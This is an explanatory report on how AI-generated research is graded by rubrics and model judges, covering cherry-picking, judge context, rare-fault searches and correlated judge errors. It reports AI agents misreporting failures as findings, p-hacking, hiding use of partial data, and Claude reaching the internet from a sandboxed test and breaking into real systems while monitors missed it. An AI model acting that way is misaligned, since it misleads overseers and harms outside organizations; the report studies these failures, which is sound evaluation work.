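In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task from a short prompt that people designed. It doesn't see the figure that the agent has to reproduce, so that the rubric will concentrate on the paper's claims and not on details such as the range of an axis. The rubrics cover the likeness of the figure, the support for the paper's claim, the soundness of the experiment, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty. Claude is also told to reward faithful smaller versions of an experiment, since the agents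 have limited resources. (The judge's scores serve to train the agents, who never see the rubric.)

People still make the important choices here, but they now make many of them once, in a prompt that affects every rubric. This takes less work and is more consistent than writing each item by hand, but a bad instruction in the prompt can distort all the rubrics in the same direction.

There are several ways to test whether a model's rubric is any good. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a measure of how far its items overlap with those in a human-written rubric:

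Precision = share of the model's items that match at least one human item

Recall = share of the human items that at least one of the model's items matches

A program turns each rubric item into a list of numbers and counts two items as a match if their cosine similarity, a measure of how close the lists are, is above 0.7. It then calculates F1 as before. This is quick, but items with similar wording can have different requirements. For example, "The study repeats each run five times" and "the study repeats each run twice" would probably match. The calculation also treats the human rubric as complete, so the model's score drops if it includes a useful item that people forgot.

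Another approach compares scores rather than wording. A judge applies the model's rubric to many responses, and the researchers calculate how closely the share of items each response satisfies tracks a human score. A model's rubric could do well on this test even if few of its items match those in a human-written rubric, since good responses tend to be good in several ways. But for the same reason, the test may not reveal that a critical item is missing.

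The evidence so far is mixed. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B with human ones, including those in *ResearchRubrics*. Without examples, the model's rubrics shared little wording with the human ones, and a judge found only moderate agreement in content. Giving the model a few examples helped slightly, and retrieving human rubrics for similar questions helped more. Qwen3-14B is fairly small, so a leading model might do considerably better.

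*FinAutoRubric* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses guidance from experts to generate rubrics for financial research, and scores the same eight responses to each question with the generated rubric and an expert's rubric. On two of three benchmarks, its scores were closer to those from the experts' rubrics than any other method's were. On the third, FrontierFinance, a rival method did about equally well. The paper links this to the experts' rubrics, which list many facts that the question didn't ask for and so favor a method that rewards long lists of facts. If that explanation is right, making a generated rubric match the experts' more closely would make it worse.

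*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that rubrics written by one model are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those written by other models. It therefore criticizes the common practice of generating a rubric once and using it to evaluate every model. It would be more sensible to score all the models with rubrics from several sources and see whether the ranking changes. Using a separate rubric for each model would hardly be better than using a single one, since the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

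Having people check a model's draft may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues worry that reviewers will anchor on the draft, correcting the items in front of them without thinking about what is missing. This is plausible, but the researchers avoided the risk by writing everything by hand and did not measure it.

### Changing the criteria while grading

People often work out what a criterion means only when they try to apply it. For example, a rubric item may require "an appropriate baseline", and a research plan may use one that is standard in the field but too weak for its claim. The graders then have to decide what "appropriate" means, and it makes sense to write the decision down.

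*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* turned this into a procedure. A human expert and a judge scored the same plans with the same rubric. The researchers looked for systematic differences between the two sets of scores, revised the rubric and the judge's prompt, and repeated the process until agreement was high enough in all six areas. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

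The procedure probably improved the rubric, but it makes the final agreement hard to interpret. The researchers report kappas on 60 plans. If they used the same plans to revise the rubric, the agreement partly comes from fitting the rubric to those plans and could be lower on new ones. Each plan also had only one human expert, so revising the rubric until the judge agrees with that expert builds the expert's preferences into it.

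Peng and colleagues revised their guidelines after a pilot round, before two groups independently labeled the full benchmark. This makes the groups' 90.4% agreement more convincing. Anyone who changes a rubric halfway through grading should regrade the earlier work, because otherwise identical submissions can get different scores depending on when they were graded.

### What expert graders noticed at Epoch AI

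In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

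*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one mistake that a less careful grader could have missed. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the maximum amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A grader working through a list might correctly pass items on whether the pilot ran, whether the report includes a failure rate and whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. To catch the faulty token budget, the grader has to ask why so many runs returned nothing and then check the settings. A new item about token budgets would catch this mistake next time, but it wouldn't catch a different faulty setting that produced equally misleading results.

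Another task was to make a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A rubric with an item for each piece of information the chart should contain would have favored the cluttered version.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a usable result

Hong and colleagues write that every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also point out that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. The models were better, for instance, at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into workable experiments. The 35% of points they missed may therefore cover most of the difficult work.

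The person who receives the work also doesn't know which 35% is wrong, so they have to check everything. A mistake like the one in the token budget can mean rerunning the whole experiment. The other items then lose most of their value, because a clear chart of invalid results is useless. A weighted average can't represent this, since it gives each item a fixed value regardless of the others.

A model's average score can rise a long way before the model completes many tasks. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements and is usable only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time, independently of the others, will produce usable work about 1.3% of the time (0.65^10). At 80% per requirement, the share is about 11%, and at 95% it is about 60%. Real requirements are usually related, which makes complete successes more common than in this example.

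In November 2026, Epoch published another round of tests with much the same outcome. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for Epoch's employees.

The 65% average from October leaves out at least one success. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If a benchmark drops tasks once models can do them, its scores will stay low even as models take over more of the job.

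Some evaluations give no partial credit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's finished freelance project with a professional's. The project counts only if the AI's version is at least as good. The best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This number is easier to interpret than a rubric score, but it doesn't show developers what went wrong with the other 84% of projects.

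A rubric can combine the two approaches by making some items mandatory. *ResearchRubrics* labels items with a weight of 4 or 5 as mandatory and the rest as optional. If the evaluator only adds up the points, an answer that misses a mandatory item worth 5 can make up for it with optional items worth 3 and 2, so the evaluator also has to report how many answers meet every mandatory item. In the invented replication above, if the paper's main result were mandatory, Agent A would fail whether the second experiment had a weight of 1 or 2. But one wrong verdict on a mandatory item can then make good work fail or bad work pass, so a person should check those verdicts.

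## What stays unverified when people choose the samples and the materials?

A rubric sets the questions a judge answers, but someone also has to choose what the judge sees. Suppose a researcher trains a model 20 times with a new method and tests one of the resulting models on part of a benchmark. A judge grades the answers using some documents, and a colleague checks 40 of the grades. The researcher chose the run, the test questions, the documents and the 40 grades. The conclusion can be wrong even if every verdict is correct, because no verdict covers the material the researcher left out.

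### Reporting the best of 20 runs

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If the new method has no effect, each run therefore has a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one of 20 independent runs does so is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

So a researcher who reports only the best run of a method that doesn't work is more likely than not to have a significant result.

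Rerunning the code with the reported seed, the number that fixes its random choices, will normally give the reported result again, so it won't reveal that the researcher picked that result from many attempts. A new seed is a better test, because if there is no real effect, it has only a 5% chance of giving another significant result. But if the researcher tried 20 different analyses of one dataset, a new seed won't help, because the result came from a chance pattern in the data. The evaluator then needs new data or a record of the other 19 analyses.

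AI agents make such searches easy. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding encourages selection, but researchers do give agents open-ended requests. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

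Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that wouldn't work on a person. They reset the agent and have it repeat the task on many smaller random samples of the data. On some samples, the original analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the one the agent reported. They compare how often the agent chooses that analysis on those favorable samples (a₁) and on the others (a₀), and then correct the reported p-value:

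corrected p = (p × a₁) / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03, and it chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favorable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194) ≈ 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of sample, p doesn't change. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. However, the correction takes many reruns and works poorly for an agent that rarely picks the same analysis twice. It also doesn't account for a person who sees a disappointing result and rewrites the prompt.

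Some research systems select favorable runs because of how their developers built them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that run several experiments and choose the most promising one. They gave each system five experiments, then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. This shouldn't have affected the choice, because test data is meant for the final check. But after the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 31.5% of the time, down from 82%. It picked the experiment with the worst, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. The models behind these systems are old, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help if the selection step still has access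 to the test scores.

Agents don't always favor flattering results. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims and gradually replaced them with negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected cherry-picking or similar practices. Two projects is a small sample, but the researchers read the raw model calls and all the code, so they could see which claims the agents had abandoned.

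### Choosing examples within a run

Selection can happen even within a single run. The unexplained subset of 20 examples that MechEvalAgent found didn't benefit its author, but Luo and colleagues found subsets that did. They gave the two systems data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70% on the full test set. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100%. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

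People also ask agents for favorable samples. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Some staff asked whether the new version had a significant effect in any seven-day period, or whether they could justify removing a particular date. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping data from unfavorable days. Its developers now audit finished sessions for such exclusions, for searches across metrics or time periods, and for experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results.

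### Logs, plans and independent samples

Full logs make selective reporting much easier to detect. Luo and colleagues had a model audit research projects for four faults, each present in half of the projects it was checking. Its overall accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. It caught 32% of selective reporting from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while false alarms stayed at about a quarter of the sound projects. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but no model can reliably infer from a paper how many runs it left out.

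The logs have to be complete, however. *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends releasing the seed, prompts, tool calls, model details and outputs needed to reconstruct a run, and says a selected transcript isn't enough. *RIDAR* (2026), an audit scheme for research agents, also covers failed and unfinished runs and changes of plan. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent can add to its records but not rewrite them. It also files each plan before the experiments that use it and notes which claims are exploratory.

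Even a perfect log covers only one project, so somebody could start the same project in 20 folders and submit the best one with its log intact. To prevent this, an outside party has to know about each attempt before the results come in.

Registering a plan beforehand makes it harder to change the hypothesis or drop a failed prediction. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep, reports each registered prediction with its outcome. Of 59 predictions for its later experiments, 45 held as written, and an appendix describes the other 14.

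The evaluator can also choose the seeds and test examples after the researcher submits the work. *PostTrainBench* similarly tests submitted models on held-out questions. This prevents the researcher from choosing the examples, but the researcher still chooses which project to submit.

### What a judge needs to see

A user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault with it in any of three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it found a price range per square foot in one of them.

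The example comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). The researchers, from the company Hosho, used seven public datasets on tasks including summarization, translation and question answering. They ran the same judges with the material that an answer had to respect, such as source passages or instructions ("informed"), and without it ("blind").

In one of the cleanest tests, three language models judged whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But even the least accurate model with the documents beat the most accurate one without them, so paying for a more expensive model didn't make up for the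 missing documents.

Giving a judge more material doesn't always make it more accurate. On news summaries, a judge that couldn't see the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a correct summary written by a person raised that figure to 70%, probably because the judge objected to true statements that the person's summary had left out. On questions with a single right answer, supplying the answer helped.

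A judge may need only a small part of the source, provided it is the right part. Kumar and colleagues gave it the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, although false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they removed those sentences and kept everything else, false alarms nearly tripled. But if the person under evaluation picks the excerpt, they can leave out the sentence that contradicts them.

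The researchers also had models revise their work after reading a judge's report. The first task used 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or format.

| | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
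| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a program's exact check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, the blind judge made the responses worse. The models fixed 90 constraints after reading its reports and broke 331, many of which the judge had wrongly flagged. In a smaller test with 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

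This blind judge saw only the response, an unusually severe restriction. In a more realistic version, the judge also saw what the user wanted but not the constraints, as might happen if a company kept them in hidden instructions. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. When the judge saw about 63% of the constraints, the share rose by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.8-point rise when it saw all of them. On the other two tasks, the blind judge's reports were not clearly worse than a bare request to revise.

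The tests on summaries and excerpts are less certain than the others, because a model graded whether the judge's complaints matched the known errors and nobody checked its grades by hand. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the experiments, and they openly report that 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. But they kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so, as they acknowledge, readers can't verify that the predictions came first.

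Human evaluators also depend on the choice of documents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might act against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on the company's internal report. METR had much more access when it later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know they can't fully check those conclusions.

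### What 40 checked items can show

Suppose the colleague checks 40 of the judge's grades and agrees with every one. If the judge is wrong at a rate p and the items are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

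For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 items, it gives a limit of 7.5%, close to the exact figure of 7.2%. The colleague's perfect agreement is therefore compatible with a judge that gets about 7% of its grades wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 items without an error.

The rule assumes a random sample in which each item provides separate evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims made by an AI code-review system, for which the rule gives an upper limit of 1.7% on the error rate. But Kwon declines to claim any upper limit, partly because the claims came from repeated reviews of only eight pieces of code and so provide less evidence than 178 separate cases would.

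Kwon also points out that a system can lower its error rate by dropping doubtful claims before anyone checks them. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and then drops 40, including 16 of the wrong ones. Only 4 of the remaining 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. But the reviewer has also dropped 24 correct claims, and nobody will know unless it keeps a list of what it dropped.

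### Searching for rare faults

A random sample is good for estimating how common a fault is but bad for finding a rare one. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, Claude had to break into a simulated system, and its instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organizations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

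A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six at fault. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. If only one run had been at fault, it would have needed to sample 95% of all runs for the same chance.

Anthropic therefore used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access. This was a sensible choice, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed them in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, which a more careful reading of the first set wouldn't have revealed.

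Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had about a 13% chance of including any of the seven runs involved in those incidents.

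The search found all four incidents, but this is only partly reassuring because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Even if the four had been a random sample, a method that misses half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The first scan could also have missed a harmful run that showed no sign of internet access. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it look in places that Anthropic didn't choose.

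Targeted samples also give a misleading picture of how common a fault is. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 outputs as suspicious. A person checks 100 flagged outputs and finds 20 faults, then checks 100 of the other 9,500 and finds one. The combined rate of 21 in 200, or 10.5%, is far too high, because the person checked a much larger share of the suspicious outputs. Weighting each group by its size gives a better estimate:

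(500 × 0.20 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1.95%

Almost half of that estimate comes from the single fault found in the unflagged group, so the estimate is very uncertain. Without any checks in that group, no one could estimate the overall rate.

Finding the right transcript may not be enough either. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation.

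## Why do evaluators share the blind spots of the models they assess?

Anthropic's monitors reached the same wrong conclusion as the model after reading its reasoning. A judge can also do this without reading the reasoning, because the judge and the model may have learned from similar material. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than independent models would. If neither can detect a whole kind of fault, they have a shared blind spot.

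Suppose an agent writes up a drug trial and a judge grades the report. Both models may lack the same knowledge. If the manufacturer recalled the trial's blood-pressure monitor after both models were trained, neither will have learned that the measurements are suspect. They may also have learned the same wrong answer or the same poor standard. Some papers treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof that a drug does nothing, and a judge that picked up this mistake will approve a report that repeats it. The judge may also favor familiar text and score a report written in its own style above an equally good one in another style.

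These causes need different remedies. Giving the judge the recall notice supplies the missing knowledge. Similarly, source documents made Kumar and colleagues' judges more accurate, and cited papers helped Skepthical find citation errors. But nothing prompts a judge that is wrong about p-values to look them up. It needs a correct reference answer or a second judge that learned something different. Neither remedy necessarily stops a judge from favoring a familiar style.

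### What shared errors do to a score

In a hypothetical test of four-option questions without an answer key, the model is right 60% of the time and the judge 80%. The judge answers each question itself and marks the model's answer correct if it matches. Judges of free text may do something similar. A reader commenting on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that asking a judge to mark an answer implicitly means asking it to answer the question and compare the results.

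If the errors are independent, both are right on 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. There are three wrong options, so they pick the same one on a third of that 8%. The measured accuracy is:

0.48 + 0.08 / 3 ≈ 51%

Now suppose that their errors are correlated. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both wrong on 15%, and they share the wrong answer in 60% of those cases:

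0.55 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 64%

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 55 |
| Only the model right | 12 | 5 |
| Only the judge right | 32 | 25 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2.7 | 9 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5.3 | 6 |
| Judge marks correct | 50.7 | 64 |

Neither the model's accuracy nor the judge's changes between the columns, but the score differs by 13 points. The correlated judge's 64% is closer to the true 60%, but it gets there by passing more of the model's wrong answers. It passes 9 of the 40, while the independent judge passes about 3, so the correlated judge's specificity is 78% instead of 93%. It might suit somebody who only wants an average, but not somebody who wants to catch errors.

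The same judge would underrate a better model. Suppose a second model is right 90% of the time. It and the judge are both right on 78% of the questions and both wrong on 8%, again with the same wrong answer in 60% of those. The second model's measured accuracy is 0.78 + 0.08 × 0.60 ≈ 83%. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the measured gap is 19. A copy of the judge that always gave the same answers would score 100% and rank above the better model, despite being right only 80% of the time.

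### How often models give the same wrong answer

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

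Agreement on the same wrong option is evidence of more than missing knowledge, because two models that simply didn't know the answer would fail on the same questions but have no reason to choose the same wrong option. However, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that choose independently would agree more often than if they picked at random. If one wrong option on every question attracted about three-quarters of all wrong answers, two such models would agree 60% of the time. People who half-remember a subject probably fall for many of the same options.

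Tempting wrong answers can't explain every shared error. A model from Google and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those roughly 3,100 questions (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A judge from a different company may therefore still share the blind spots of the model it assesses.

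More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after controlling for shared developers. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation above the average accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy added less (about 5 points) than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

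Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. When a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong for it. If 5% of the keys were wrong, these questions would make up at most a tenth of the recorded errors of a model that scored 50%, but up to a third of those of a model that scored 85%. So the recorded errors of better models could look more alike even if their real mistakes were not.

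Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes matched job descriptions, which is closer to grading research because there is no answer key. They measured how each model's ratings differed from a person's, then correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from the person's own errors, because if the person rated a resume too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would seem too generous.

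To see how correlated errors affect an evaluation, the researchers used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the key. The results on Helm followed the pattern of the worked example, with every judge overstating the accuracy of weaker models, especially related models, and understating the accuracy of stronger ones. The researchers recommend checking each combination of model and judge against correct answers, since a single correction for the judge would not remove errors that depend on which model it is judging.

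These judges had no explanations to evaluate. A judge given a worked solution might detect a bad step that leads to the answer it would have given, but it might equally accept the step.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models will often agree without sharing any flaw, just as two graders who pass most things will. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different chance agreement. Kappa calculates that from how often each rater uses each label, which makes little sense for multiple-choice questions because option B means something different every time. CAPA uses the agreement of two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones, and spreads their wrong answers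 evenly over the wrong options. In the example above, that is the 51% from the first calculation. The observed agreement is 64%, so:

CAPA = (0.64 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) ≈ 0.27

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict. An older measure, error consistency, counts any question that both models get wrong as agreement. In the example, it would count all 15 such questions, including the 6 where the models gave different answers.

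CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model gives to each option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. This captures similarity that comparing only the top answers would miss. For example, if one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same.

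Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favor models similar to themselves. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

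The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Across all the models, the average correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to that judge was 0.84. Much of that correlation could arise because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but was statistically significant for all nine judges.

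Leaving the judge's own model out of a ranking is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair. But it isn't clear from the experiment exactly why judges gave similar models higher scores. The judges read answers in each model's own words, so a similar model might have benefited from a familiar style as well as from shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

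They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found, like Kim and colleagues, that the mistakes of better models were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training contributes to it. If the trend continues, each new generation of models will be harder for people to check, and other models will be able to catch fewer of its errors. The trend would also reduce the effective number of judges in a panel.

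### A different kind of judge with the same errors

The judges discussed so far all write text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges with a different design make different mistakes. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 rubric items from seven benchmarks with human labels. Decision models write no text and only return a probability for each permitted answer.

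Jev and the language models agreed with one another more than with people on all seven tasks that used a rating scale. The table shows four of these tasks. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, and the last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Task | Judges with one another | Judges with the human labels | Human raters with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
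| Whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The essays are the clearest case of the judges sharing a standard that differs from people's. The human raters agreed fairly well with one another, so the judges had a consistent standard to match. But the human raters placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. When rating whole conversations, people agreed with one another so little that a judge could hardly have matched them, which makes the judges' agreement among themselves more striking.

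Rao and Callison-Burch then picked Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of these seven tasks, 84 in all, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The estimated rate if errors were independent was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an estimated 47.9% if errors were independent.

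Longer reasoning and larger models made little difference. The language models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors when set to reason at greater length, and larger models from the same developers repeated 94.8%. The shared errors therefore don't seem to come from carelessness.

The cause is still unknown. The judges may take criteria too literally, hesitate to award top marks, or share assumptions from training. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric never stated, in which case the judges were applying the rubric as written. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. Of Jev's 84 confident mistakes, 72 had several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch write of these explanations that "our data cannot tell them apart".

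Some of these explanations could be separated by having untrained people grade the same items with only the text that the judges received. If these people made the same mistakes as the judges, the rubric would be at fault, and adding the missing conventions or some example essays should help. Otherwise, a shared habit from training would be more likely.

### How one model's preferences reach another

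Models from different developers can share habits because companies often use one model to write or label training examples for another, and the second model picks up the first one's answers and style. If the first model or a close relative later serves as the judge, it will be grading work that resembles its own. Researchers call this preference leakage. *Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (Kantamneni, 2026) summarizes a paper which found that judges preferred the output of a related model when it was the same model, when one had inherited from the other, and when they merely belonged to the same family.

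The Decider may be an example of leakage. Its published training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the data, and one of the three language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison was GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family. The Decider's documentation doesn't give the number of these labels, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to the shared errors. The other judges' developers haven't disclosed any training data. For most pairs of model and judge, outsiders therefore can't rule out leakage and can only measure whether the errors overlap.

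Leakage is a bigger concern if everyone uses the same few judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies and found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges. They warn that judges may share failure modes with the models they assess. If one company's models have a blind spot about a drug interaction, many of these studies could miss the same errors, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

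Giving copies of one model different roles doesn't remove their shared blind spots. Kantamneni had four copies of Claude Opus approve proposals, in roles that included chief architect and critic. The roles may lead the copies to focus on different parts of a proposal, but all four have the same training.

### Whether judges prefer their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or that of models in its family, above equally good work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries and reported that models could recognize their own, and that the models better at this also preferred their own more strongly. More recently, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

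The word "equally" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) objects that a model in the 2024 experiment might have preferred its own summary because that summary was better. A strong model that always picks its own answer over a weak model's may be right every time. To measure bias, researchers have to hold quality constant, and the result depends a good deal on how they do it.

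The most direct way to check whether a judge favors its own answers is to compare its scores with human ratings of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of over 5,000 answers and looked for score differences that the ratings didn't explain. Some of the nine judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers too high, and these two also favored other models from their own families. The method relies on the experts noticing everything that makes an answer good, because any merit that they miss but the judge rewards will count as bias.

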